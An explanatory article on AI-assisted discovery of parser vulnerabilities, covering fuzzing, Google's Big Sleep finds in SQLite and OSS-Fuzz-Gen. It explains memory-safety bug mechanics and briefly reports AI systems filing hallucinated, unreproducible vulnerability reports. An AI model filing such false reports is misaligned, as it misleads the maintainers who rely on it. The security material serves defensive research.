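# What AI vulnerability-discovery results show about finding bugs in parsing code

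## Parsers, their bugs and the ways of finding them

A parser is code that reads raw input, such as an image file, a network packet or a database query, and turns it into structured data the rest of a program can use. Nearly every program contains several. A browser parses web pages, fonts, images and certificates, and a video player parses a file's headers before decoding any frames. Mistakes in parsers have long caused security holes. Since 2024, companies and researchers have credited AI systems with finding such mistakes in widely used open-source projects, including the database engine SQLite, the cryptography library OpenSSL and the video library FFmpeg.

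Parsers are exposed because they handle data from outside the program. Programmers write them for files that follow the format, but whoever makes a file can break the format. The exposure varies between libraries, so the same mistake can be serious in one program and nearly harmless in another. SQLite's developers point out in their commentary on security reports that libraries such as libjpeg, libzip and OpenSSL take input directly from people who may be hostile, whereas the commands that reach a database engine normally come from the application that uses it.

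Many of the parsers discussed here are written in C or C++, which make the programmer responsible for keeping every read and write within the correct area of memory. An error that lets a program read or write memory it should not is a memory-safety bug. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes these bugs as still the largest class of serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ code.

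### A length field and a missing check

Suppose a file format stores its data in records. Each record opens with a 4-byte header that holds one number, the length of the record, and this length counts the header as well. A record that carries the five letters HELLO therefore has a stated length of 9. The parser reads the 9, subtracts 4 and copies 5 bytes into a buffer, a piece of memory set aside for the purpose:

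```
length  = read_32_bit_number(record)
payload = length - 4
copy(buffer, record + 4, payload)
```

Suppose a file gives the record's length as 2. No valid record can be that short, since the header alone takes up 4 bytes, but the three lines don't check for this. The subtraction gives 2 − 4 = −2. An unsigned 32-bit number can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295, so the result wraps round, like a mileage counter turning backwards past zero, to 2³² − 2 = 4,294,967,294. The third line then starts to copy that many bytes from a tiny record into a small buffer, reading past the end of the record and writing past the end of the buffer. Writing past the end of the buffer is called a buffer overflow.

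The parser needs to reject every stated length under 4 before the subtraction. An upper limit on the stated length would not catch this file, because 2 is below any sensible limit. Checking the payload length against the buffer size would catch it, but only because the payload length is unsigned. If it were signed, it would be −2, which is smaller than any buffer size and would pass the check.

SQLite's developers fixed a real bug of this kind, CVE-2026-11824, in version 3.53.2 on 3 June 2026. (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public catalogue of reported flaws.) The bug was in FTS5, SQLite's extension for full-text search, which indexes where each word occurs and stores the index in pages inside the database file. Every page begins with a 4-byte header containing a number, szLeaf, that gives the length of the page's main part including the header, so an empty page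 has a szLeaf of 4. According to *CVE-2026-11824 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a szLeaf below 4 on a continuation page caused an integer underflow and then an overflow on the heap, memory a program reserves as it runs.

Before the fix, the code in SQLite's *fts5_index.c* differed from the textbook case in one respect. It used signed numbers, so subtracting 4 from a szLeaf of 2 gave −2 instead of wrapping around to about four billion. The subtraction was in fts5ChunkIterate, a function that collects the list of positions for a word piece by piece when the list is too long for one page. It started with a count of the bytes still to come. On each further page, it took szLeaf − 4 bytes, or the remaining count if that was smaller, passed the piece on for copying, and subtracted the piece's size from the count. The copying routine skipped pieces of negative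 size, but subtracting −2 raised the count by 2. SQLite had already sized the buffer from the original count, so later pages could supply more bytes than the buffer could hold. Elsewhere in the same file, the code checked whether an offset from a page was below 4 and reported a corrupt index if it was, but this function had no such check.

The two official accounts differ on who could have triggered the bug. The NVD text, which the security company VulnCheck supplied with a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, describes an attacker who provides a crafted database. According to SQLite's own entry, the attacker must be able to run arbitrary SQL commands on a system that has FTS5 enabled and a protective setting switched off. That setting stops ordinary SQL from deliberately corrupting the database file, according to SQLite's documentation. There is also no record that an AI system found the bug.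 The full entry in another vulnerability database, GCVE (2026), credits one named person and lists the method of discovery as unknown.

FTS5 had had similar bugs before. SQLite's *Check-in 156d612800* (2019) fixed a potential buffer overrun that corrupt database records could cause in the same extension, and in July 2025 the developers fixed CVE-2025-7709, in which a corrupt FTS5 index caused an integer overflow that led to out-of-bounds memory access. Variant analysis is the search for unfixed relatives of a fixed bug, for example by reading one of these fixes and searching the neighbouring code for the same omission. A match is not necessarily a bug, because a second function may lack the check and still be safe if every caller has already limited its input.

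### Bugs that touch no forbidden memory

A logic bug is a gap between what code does and what its specification or security model requires, with no illegal memory access. For example, websites prove their identity with signed files called certificates. A program must reject a certificate that has expired or whose signer had no authority to sign it, but a parser that skips the relevant field will accept it. The program may then connect to an impostor while running normally, with every read and write legal.

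Another kind of logic bug requires two parsers. For example, a filter may inspect messages on their way to a server, and a message may contain two different values for its own length. If the filter uses the first value and the server uses the second, they place the end of the message at different points, and the server acts on text that the filter never examined as a message. Each program may look reasonable by itself. Testing either one alone will not reveal the bug, because it lies in the difference between them.

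CVE-2021-20223, in FTS5, is a mild example of a fault without a memory error. A coding mistake made searches return inconsistent and incorrect results under obscure circumstances. SQLite's developers say it was a malfunction and not a vulnerability. Somebody had to know the correct results to notice the mistake. In practice, the two kinds of bug differ in their oracle, which is whatever decides that a bug has occurred. Memory errors have a mechanical oracle that takes little effort to use. The oracle for a logic bug has to embody the correct behaviour. It can be an assertion in the code (a condition that the programmer has declared must always hold), a second implementation to compare with, or a human reviewer who has read the specification.

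A bug can be both a logic error and a memory error. De Wachter and colleagues show one from cJSON, a C library for the JSON data format, in a function that turns digits into an array index. Its loop should stop at the first character that is not a digit, but half of the test checked the first character of the text instead of the current one, a mistake fixed by changing one token. Letters after a leading digit therefore counted as digits. The text "1A" became 10 × 1 + 17 = 27, since the code for A is 17 places above the code for 0. This is a logic error because the parser accepts text that the format forbids, but according to the CVE record it results in an out-of-bounds memory access.

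### Fuzzing and what stops it

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. The most common form today is guided by coverage, the share of the program's code that the inputs have executed. The work starts with a fuzz target, or harness, which is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. *LibFuzzer.rst*, the manual for the LLVM compiler project's fuzzer, describes the target as a function that accepts an array of bytes. For the record format above, it would be a few lines that pass those bytes to the parser and return. LLVM advises programmers to write a separate, narrow target for each data format.

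Next, the user supplies seed inputs, usually a few valid files. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random (for example, by flipping a bit, deleting a block or overwriting a number) and runs the target on the result. Counters inserted by the compiler record which parts of the code ran. If the changed file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it to mutate again later. Otherwise it discards the file. Over millions of repetitions, this loop can turn a crude seed into inputs that reach code deep inside a parser, without any description of the format.

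A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would miss bugs. The four-billion-byte copy would surely crash the program, but a write that runs two bytes past the end of a buffer may do no visible harm. Fuzzing therefore relies on sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into the program to stop it at the moment of the fault. AddressSanitizer (ASan) catches illegal memory accesses. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation lists two more: UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, for operations such as signed overflow that the C and C++ standards leave undefined, and MemorySanitizer, for reads of memory that the program never filled. SQLite's developers write in their list of CVEs that CVE-2021-20227, in which the program read a piece of memory after releasing it (a use-after-free), is undetectable without a memory sanitizer. When a sanitizer stops the program, the fuzzer saves the file that triggered the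 fault. An input that reproducibly triggers a bug is called a proof of vulnerability, or PoV.

A fuzzer would find the record with length 2 almost at once, because overwriting a number with a small one is among the first things it tries. It has a harder time with comparisons. Suppose the parser first checks four bytes against a fixed constant, a "magic number", and rejects the file if they differ. Four bytes can take 2³² = 4,294,967,296 values, and a fuzzer that guesses blindly needs that many attempts on average. At 10,000 runs a second:

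4,294,967,296 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 429,500 seconds ≈ 5 days

At about 10,000 guesses per second, a fuzzer can find a 4-byte constant in an hour or take two weeks, depending on luck. An 8-byte constant would take about 58 million years on average. When the program compares all the bytes at once, coverage feedback doesn't help, because a guess with three correct bytes executes the same code as a guess with none. If the program compares one byte at a time, however, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer keeps that input. The average for a 4-byte constant then drops to 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, or about a tenth of a second, provided the mutations fall on the right byte.

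Fuzzers can avoid the five-day wait in several ways. A valid seed file already contains the constant. A dictionary, which is a prepared list of the format's constants and keywords, lets the fuzzer insert whole values. With comparison tracing, the compiler adds code that reports both sides of each comparison as the program runs, so the fuzzer can identify the value the parser compares its input with and copy it into the file.

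Other obstacles are harder to get past. A checksum is computed from all the other bytes, so nearly every mutation makes it wrong and the parser rejects the file before any interesting code runs. Comparison tracing can sometimes correct the checksum, but the next mutation makes it wrong again, so testers often disable the check in the build they fuzz. Compression makes it hard for the fuzzer to make small changes to the content, because one altered bit in a compressed file can garble everything that follows it once unpacked. In languages with a grammar, such as SQL, random edits to a query mostly produce syntax errors, which repeatedly exercise the first stage of the parser but rarely reach the later ones. Testers can write a generator that produces only grammatical queries, but that takes work for each language and leaves out whatever its author did not think of.

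A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it never runs, and in 2023 Google reported that OSS-Fuzz, its free service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, reached only about 30% of a project's code on average. Even full coverage would not guarantee finding a bug. The record with a correct length of 9 runs all three lines of the faulty parser without revealing the bug, which appears only for certain values. To trigger the FTS5 bug, a fuzzer would have needed a database sound enough to open, an index entry long enough to continue onto another page, a wrong length on exactly that page, and then a search. The need for this combination may be why the bug survived in a project whose documentation describes it as "extensively fuzz-tested" but notes that bugs still occur.

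### Language-model agents and four questions

A large language model, unlike an ordinary fuzzer, can read the source code. In an agent, the model works in a loop with tools: it opens files, searches for the callers of a function, writes a test input, runs the program under a sanitizer, reads the report and tries again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it these tools, its instructions and the tools' results. Such an agent can copy a magic number from the code and write a short script to compute a checksum. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a fully automatic system that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities, and it may combine language models with ordinary fuzzers. The most valued find for any of these systems is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers when someone finds it.

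Agents and models also produce false reports. In 2026, SQLite's developers marked six CVE numbers as unreproducible and apparently the hallucinations of an AI. Other AI reports led them to change their code, and the notes to a July 2026 release describe its changes as fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs" (SQLite, 2026). A count of reported bugs alone therefore shows little. Four questions help to distinguish one claimed find from another.

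1. What did the system receive? It may have had the source code of a whole project, or a finished fuzz target, or a diff, which is the list of lines that a change added and removed. It may also have had a hint. To ask a model whether szLeaf can be smaller than 4 in fts5ChunkIterate is to leave it very little to discover. In variant analysis the earlier fix serves as the hint.

2. What could it run? A model that can only read code may suspect a missing check, but it has to work out by reading alone whether some distant caller already excludes the bad value. One that can compile the program and execute a test gets an answer from the program itself.

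3. What oracle confirmed the bug? De Wachter and colleagues counted a finding only if it crashed under AddressSanitizer and then crashed again in a separate hardened build, and a person had to sign off before anything went to the maintainers. Even so, they note, the security relevance of a crash depends on whether untrusted input can reach the failing code in the real program. A CVE number is weaker evidence than it looks. SQLite's developers do not write the CVEs about their own software; third parties do, often without consulting them, and the developers complain that these authors gain prestige or money by the number and severity of their entries.

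4. Did the bug lie in the parser itself, or in code that parsed input reaches? SQLite has had both. CVE-2024-0232 was a use-after-free inside its JSON parser. In CVE-2025-3277 the SQL parser did nothing wrong: a perfectly grammatical call to the text function concat_ws(), with a separator of more than 2 megabytes, made a later calculation of the buffer size overflow. A fuzzer or an agent may reach both through the same entrance, and a headline will call both a bug in SQLite, but only the first is evidence about finding bugs in parsing code. CVE-2026-11824 belongs with the first, since fts5ChunkIterate was reading raw pages from the database file and taking their stated length at face value.

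## Big Sleep and the SQLite bug of 2024

In 2024 a Google system called Big Sleep found a memory-safety bug in SQLite, which became the most cited early example of an AI agent finding a vulnerability in real software. Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) described in June of that year. The two belong to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, which had worked on Naptime since mid-2023, mainly to automate variant analysis. (The name refers to the naps they hoped to take while it did their job.)

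### Naptime and its test scores

Naptime is a scaffold that gives a language model four tools, chosen to match how a human researcher works. A code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it. A debugger runs the program on an input the model has written, pauses it at chosen points and reports the values of variables there. A script runner lets the model write Python programs to do arithmetic or build inputs that need exact bytes. The model uses a reporter to end the run, either by claiming success or by giving up.

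When the agent reports success, a separate controller checks whether the input really produces the agreed result, normally a crash of the program, which Naptime compiles with AddressSanitizer. Glazunov and Brand call this principle "perfect verification". It removes one kind of false report, the convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist. It can't measure how serious a crash is, and it misses logic bugs that don't cause a crash.

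Automatic checking also makes it easy to repeat attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but found this very inefficient. Naptime instead starts many independent runs of up to 16 steps each, and the controller picks out any that succeed.

The two researchers measured Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta that includes small, artificially generated C++ programs with memory bugs. Meta had given each model a program's whole source file and asked for one input string, without letting the model reason in writing or run anything. Scores were low, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models still needed to improve.

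One of the test programs is in effect a tiny parser. It reads a 4-byte number, then a second 4-byte number giving the length of a text, then the text itself, which it copies into a 32-byte buffer without checking that it fits. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a long row of As. Sending too much text was the right idea, but the program reads the first four As as the length. The code for A is 41 in hexadecimal, so the length becomes hexadecimal 41414141, about 1.09 billion, and the program rejects the input because it doesn't contain that much text. A model with a script runner can write the four length bytes correctly, and one with a debugger can see the rejection and try again.

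The table gives the scores that Glazunov and Brand reported for the two strongest models they tested, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected), GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
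| Advanced memory corruption (corrected), Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times. That figure compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 in Meta's paper, from a single attempt, with Naptime's score of 1.00, from ten attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, the gain on the buffer-overflow tests is still very large. On the advanced tests it is much smaller, and in a single attempt Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

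The advanced tests needed correcting because a model could pass many of them without finding the intended bug. A function that decoded single characters contained an assertion that failed on anything other than a hexadecimal digit, so almost any wrong letter could crash the program, and the automatic check was designed to count a crash as a success. After Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's score after 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

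Meta didn't mention in its prompt for the buffer-overflow tests that the task involved a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added this in one sentence, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after 20 attempts.

Glazunov and Brand were cautious about their own results. Every test program contained a bug, and the input always arrived by the same route. They wrote that in a large real program, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work.

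### The run on SQLite

Variant analysis avoids part of this difficulty because an earlier change to the code suggests where to look. By the autumn of 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and its team tried this approach on SQLite. They chose SQLite because Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a null-pointer dereference there earlier that year. According to Google Project Zero's account, the team collected recent commits (recorded changes to the source code) and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a commit's message and diff and told it to search the current code for related problems the change might not have fixed.

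SC Media's *Google's Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* (2024) describes the starting point as a previous vulnerability. Project Zero describes the commit that led to the find less specifically, as a fairly large and non-obvious change. The commit concerned virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table to anyone writing a query, but program code computes its rows on demand. For example, the virtual table generate_series can supply the numbers from 1 to 10 as ten rows, although no file contains them. Before SQLite runs a query on a virtual table, its query planner passes the query's conditions to a function belonging to that table, and the function determines which conditions can narrow the search.

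The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its first message, it summarised the diff as a change to how the planner treats conditions shared between the branches of an OR. It picked out two planner functions, allocateIndexInfo and whereLoopAddVirtualOne, as the most likely places for a mistake. After reading more of the code, the agent modified a test case that SQLite's developers had included with the commit and ran it in the debugger. SQLite stopped with an error because the test needed a module named tcl that was missing from Google's build.

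In its next message, the agent identified this problem and proposed using a different virtual table that the build did contain. It searched the source, found several in SQLite's command-line shell, and chose generate_series. Project Zero noted that in some other runs the model used generate_series without looking anything up, so it had evidently learned about SQLite in training. The result may therefore not carry over to a file format that hardly anyone has written about.

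A few steps later, the agent had a query that reached whereLoopAddVirtualOne. SQLite then called seriesBestIndex, the planning function of generate_series, and the program stopped at a failed assertion.

Before the crash, the agent had described the bug it was looking for only vaguely, as incorrect handling of constraints. It had started from a change to OR conditions and ended up at a different bug only loosely related to the commit, which Project Zero's researchers say is common when people do variant analysis by hand. After the crash, the agent's explanations became much more precise. It named the field that held the bad value, worked out which values would make the assertion fail, and wrote a one-line query to select the row from generate_series whose ROWID is 1. The query crashed the program, and the agent reported success with a summary that the team considered almost ready to send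 to the developers. The analysis still listed two of the table's columns in the wrong order, but this didn't affect its conclusion.

The model had therefore narrowed the search to one small part of the query planner and written valid queries for it, and a check that SQLite's developers had put in the code detected the bug. The model diagnosed the exact cause only after the debugger had shown where the program failed. Project Zero published highlights from one successful run but did not say how many commits the team tried, how many runs found nothing or how much the computing cost.

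### A column number of −1

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0. When a condition in a query refers to a column, the planner stores that column's number in a field named iColumn. If the condition refers to ROWID, a number that identifies each row but isn't an ordinary column, the planner stores −1 instead. This −1 is a sentinel, a value that marks a special case, and all code that reads iColumn has to handle it.

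In generate_series, column 0 holds the generated value, and columns 1, 2 and 3 hold the parameters start, stop and step. The function seriesBestIndex keeps its notes on the parameters in an array, aIdx, whose positions also count from 0. It therefore subtracts 1 from the column number. Simplified, the code ran:

```
iCol = iColumn - 1
assert( iCol >= 0 and iCol <= 2 )
aIdx[iCol] = i
```

A condition on start gives 1 − 1 = 0, the first position in the array. But a condition on ROWID gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the program writes two 4-byte entries, or 8 bytes, before the start of the array. Programmers call this a stack buffer underflow because the array is on the stack, the memory that holds a function's local variables. In Google's tests without the assertion, the write changed half of a pointer that the function was about to use again, and Project Zero judged the bug likely to be exploitable.

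The mistake resembles the one in FTS5, where a szLeaf below 4 made a subtraction go negative. In both, the arithmetic is correct for ordinary values but wrong for a value that the code fails to exclude. The bad szLeaf comes from the database file, where an attacker can write anything, whereas SQLite itself produced the −1 after its parser had correctly accepted a grammatical query. The programmer who wrote seriesBestIndex had stated the right condition in the assertion, but SQLite's release builds leave assertions out. Google had given the agent a build with assertions enabled, and the assertion served as the oracle.

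The bug was therefore in code that runs after the parser, in query planning for an extension. Finding it is not evidence that an AI system can find a missing length check in an image decoder or a misread field in a certificate. The result is indirectly relevant to parsers because the model wrote grammatical queries without a grammar or generator from the team, and these easily got past the parser, which rejects most of an ordinary fuzzer's attempts. That skill is less useful for testing the parser itself, where the input that reveals a bug is often malformed in one exact place.

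According to SC Media, SQLite's developers fixed the bug on 9 October 2024, the day Google reported it, while it was still only in a development version, so few users could have encountered it.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

One short query can trigger the bug, so Project Zero investigated why fuzzing had missed it in a program as heavily fuzzed as SQLite. Much of the reason was how the fuzz targets were configured. OSS-Fuzz built its SQLite target without the generate_series extension, and another target, fuzzingshell.c, included an older version of seriesBestIndex that didn't have the bug. Neither target contained the faulty code, so neither could have found the bug however long it ran. SQLite's repository for AFL (American Fuzzy Lop, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer) had a configuration for the same command-line program that Google gave the agent, but hardly anyone seems to have used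 it.

The team then ran AFL on the command-line program, following SQLite's documentation. They first checked that the seed inputs contained the words generate_series and rowid. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't make the bug easy to find either. The team concluded that AFL would find it quickly only if one of the seeds was already very close to the query that triggers it.

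The code suggests why coverage was a poor guide. A harmless condition on start goes through the same subtraction and the same write as a condition on ROWID. Once a fuzzer has run a query with a condition on start, a query that mentions ROWID covers no new lines there, so it doesn't register as progress.

The comparison with AFL was uneven. The team admitted that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, and its 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing was short compared with OSS-Fuzz, which runs continuously. The agent also started from a diff about virtual tables, and the team did not publish its computing time, so it can't be compared with AFL's.

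The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. For this bug, such a fuzzer could list SQLite's virtual tables and combine each one with conditions on every column, including ROWID. It would soon produce the combination that triggers the bug. But someone would first have to write the fuzzer and include ROWID in the list, whereas the agent needed only a build of the program and a recent commit. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence that the agent reduces human preparation than that it outperforms fuzzing.

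### CVE-2025-6965 and the tip-off

Google's next prominent find was also in SQLite. In *A summer of security*, published on 15 July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2025), wrote that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw that only attackers had known about and that was at risk of being exploited. Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop attackers from exploiting a vulnerability in the wild.

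The flaw involves aggregates, functions such as SUM and COUNT that compute one value from many rows. According to Google's description in the public CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a query could have more aggregate terms than available columns, which could corrupt memory. The record classes the error as numeric truncation, meaning a program stores a number in a field too small to hold it. For example, a signed 16-bit field can hold at most 32,767, so storing 40,000 in it leaves 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. SQLite's maintainers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), described an integer overflow that makes the program read past the end of an array, and said an attacker would need to be able to inject arbitrary SQL statements.

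A notice on Openwall's *oss-security mailing list* places the error in findOrCreateAggInfoColumn, which handles the columns that aggregates refer to. Big Sleep's two best-known SQLite finds, this one and the bug in seriesBestIndex, are both in code that runs after a query has been parsed.

The AI's contribution is harder to establish than for the 2024 bug, because Google didn't publish the agent's run. A Google spokesperson gave the fullest account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat-intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not identify the vulnerability. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Google declined to reveal the clues or name the attackers.

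In this case, the system or its operators received some information about a particular bug that somebody else had already found. The search could have been nearly open-ended if the clues showed little more than an interest in SQLite, or quite narrow if they included part of a query. Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a human doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code and spot the vulnerability by hand. That suggests the agent was comparing versions and again had something like a diff to work from.

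The CVE record also gives Big Sleep less credit for the discovery than the announcement did. It names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep", whereas The Hacker News attributed the discovery to Big Sleep alone. The record's wording is closer to the spokesperson's account of people using a tool to follow up a lead. Google's severity score in the record is 7.2 out of 10, which is rated "high", whereas the announcement called the bug "critical".

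The find still mattered, because attackers had the bug and SQLite's developers did not know of it. The fix came out in version 3.50.2. But it is weaker evidence of what an AI agent can discover than the 2024 find, for which Google published the starting point, the tools, parts of the agent's reasoning and the failed assertion.

### The published finds since 2025

Parsing software is much more prominent in the first batch of finds that Google made public. On 4 August 2025 Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced the first 20 vulnerabilities reported from Big Sleep. Dataconomy (2025) wrote that they mainly affected software such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, a suite for editing and converting images. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* listed seven kinds of software. Four of them (a bitmap converter, a multimedia framework, printer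 filters and a transformer for XML documents) work mainly on images, media or documents. The other three were a graphics layer, a JavaScript engine and the Redis database.

This count of programs doesn't show how many of the 20 bugs were in parsers. An image converter, for example, has code that reads files and code that resizes and recolours images, and a bug can be in either. When Google announced the batch, it withheld technical details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the bugs. At least one Big Sleep report did concern code that reads a media format. That report was about FFmpeg's support for video from a 1995 computer game, and It's FOSS recounted the public dispute over it.

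The 20 bugs were found differently from the SQLite bug of 2024. According to iTnews, they came from a large-scale run, and the agent found and reproduced each one without human intervention. Naptime also used reproduction as a safeguard.

A longer list exists for 2026, but it doesn't separate the vulnerabilities the AI found from the rest. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the recipient, product and date of each vulnerability the team reports, without technical details. On 3 November 2026, the page showed 107 reports for the year. Judging by the product names, 67 concerned software for images, video or audio, including 35 in Apple's image codecs, which compress and decompress pictures. Another four concerned FreeType, a library that reads font files.

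These numbers show that Project Zero was finding many bugs in software that relies heavily on parsing. The bugs can't be credited to Big Sleep, because the page does not distinguish its finds from those of human researchers or ordinary fuzzers. On 25 August 2026, the team sent 14 reports about image codecs to Apple. One would expect a batch of that size from an automated search, but a person with a good new fuzz target can also produce one. The team may also have decided to concentrate on image codecs that year.

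According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team worked with Big Sleep in 2025, and it found bugs in the browser's graphics code and in V8, its JavaScript engine. By July 2026, Chrome's developers were running Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google DeepMind security tool, every 24 hours on all changes to the browser. In May alone, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, one of them critical. As in the SQLite experiment, the agent starts from a recent change and looks for bugs in code that has not yet been released. Google did not say how many of the May vulnerabilities were in parsers or how many each tool found.

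Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, but that total can't be attributed to Big Sleep. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a different agent on Gemini, later adding other models, and by March the team had received more outside reports than in all of 2025. Unlike Naptime, the Chrome agent analyses source code without running it and has a second "critic" agent review its findings against the developers' notes on which inputs the browser should trust. Tests that reproduce a bug come later, when the team's largely automated system sorts the incoming reports.

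Chrome's developers still use fuzzing alongside these agents, and find it especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. They are also using Rust, a programming language designed to prevent most memory-safety bugs, to rewrite some of the most bug-prone components, such as complex data parsers, image codecs and font code.

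## OSS-Fuzz-Gen: language models that write fuzz targets

Big Sleep's language model wrote the query that crashed SQLite. In OSS-Fuzz-Gen, another Google project, the model only writes a fuzz target for a chosen function. An ordinary fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the function fail, and a sanitizer confirms the failure. The model has to work out how to call the function correctly, which programmers otherwise do, but it doesn't have to identify a possible bug.

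A shortage of fuzz targets had limited OSS-Fuzz. When Google announced the work in August 2023, it cited research suggesting that adding fuzz targets was the most effective way to raise coverage. Writing a target requires knowledge of the project, and many maintainers are volunteers.

### From an untested function to a crash report

A tool called Fuzz Introspector first picks out promising code that existing targets hardly reach. OSS-Fuzz-Gen then builds a prompt from a function's signature (its name and the types of its arguments), its source code and the source code of functions that call it. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) includes a prompt for fuzzing a function that decodes base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. The function takes an output buffer, the text, the text's length and a choice of character set. A fuzzer supplies only a string of bytes, so the target has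 to create the buffer, choose the character set and pass on the bytes with the right length.

The first draft may not compile, for example because it uses a type that the library doesn't have. OSS-Fuzz-Gen then sends the compiler's error messages back to the model and asks for a correction.

A target that compiles can still be wrong, so the system runs it briefly. An instant crash suggests a mistake in the target. In one of Google's examples, a target called an SQLite function that opens a single large value in a table, but the table didn't exist. The model identified the problem and added a command to create the table first.

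The corrected target then runs for longer. If it crashes, the model receives the crash report, the target and the relevant project code, and has to determine whether the bug is in the target or the project. In an example from Google, AddressSanitizer reported a use-after-free inside the compression function of Snappy, a compression library. The target had given Snappy pointers to data it had already freed, and the model correctly attributed the bug to the target.

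### The 2023 trial

In 2023 the system could only draft targets and repair compilation errors. At first none of its targets compiled. After Google's team revised the prompts several times, sample projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in code coverage. The line coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML parser, rose from 38% to 69% without help from the team. Google estimated that achieving this by hand would have taken at least a day, and that covering all OSS-Fuzz projects by hand would take several years.

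The trial also produced a working target for OpenSSL that rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a bug in parsing code that no fuzz target had previously covered. Names in certificates can contain international characters in Punycode, an encoding that uses only ASCII characters. OpenSSL decoded them into an array of 4-byte numbers, but its check for a full array used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". If the array had room for 10 characters and already held 10, the check didn't stop the decoder, because 10 is not greater than 10, and the decoder could write an 11th character past the end.

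OpenSSL's developers had fixed this bug in November 2022. The rediscovery showed that a generated target could lead a fuzzer to a serious parsing bug. But choosing where to look is a large part of finding an unknown bug, and Google did not say whether the team had chosen that function because it already knew about this one.

### Coverage gains in 2024

Google released the framework as open source in January 2024. In an experiment on 297 projects that month, it produced targets that added coverage in 160 C and C++ projects. By November the number had reached 272, with more than 370,000 newly covered lines in total. Google credited the improvement to adding more about each project to the prompts, such as type definitions and existing unit tests, and to letting the model run its targets, correct them and sort the resulting crashes.

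The largest gain in a single project was from 77 covered lines to 5,434, which Google described as a 7,000% increase. Google's table on the OSS-Fuzz-Gen page shows that the project was oneDNN, which is a library of neural-network calculations, not a parser. The percentage is so large mostly because the existing target had compiled and linked only 210 lines of oneDNN's code.

Parsers in the same table had smaller gains. Generated targets added 6,646 lines to the 3,409 already covered in pugixml, an XML parser, and 958 lines to the 647 already covered in RapidJSON. Six of the 21 listed projects are libraries for the text formats JSON, XML or TOML. They suit this method well because their main functions often take text, which a fuzzer can supply directly.

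Generated targets work better as a supplement to human-written ones than as a replacement. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their LLM-based system of the same name with several others on 20 C and C++ libraries. FuzzAgent covered 179,619 branches (the alternative paths at each decision), 45.1% more than OSS-Fuzz's existing targets and 191.2% more than OSS-Fuzz-Gen's. These figures imply about 124,000 branches for the existing targets and 62,000 for OSS-Fuzz-Gen's. However, the developers of a competing system ran this comparison, and OSS-Fuzz-Gen has a different aim, to reach code that the existing targets miss.

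### The 26 vulnerabilities

In November 2024 Google announced 26 new vulnerabilities found with AI-generated and AI-enhanced fuzz targets, in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Ecosyste.ms' *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*, an index entry for a copy of the project, includes the table of the 26 bugs. Twenty-four are memory errors: 17 out-of-bounds reads, one out-of-bounds write, two that allowed both, one stack buffer underflow, two uses of uninitialised memory and one use-after-free. The other two are a Java flaw that could let an attacker run code and a regular expression that could tie up a program. Both were still awaiting the maintainers' assessment.

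The early table left out the project's name for nine of the bugs. A later version from Google appears to name the project for six of them, judging by the bug types and settings, which makes 23 bugs with a known project.

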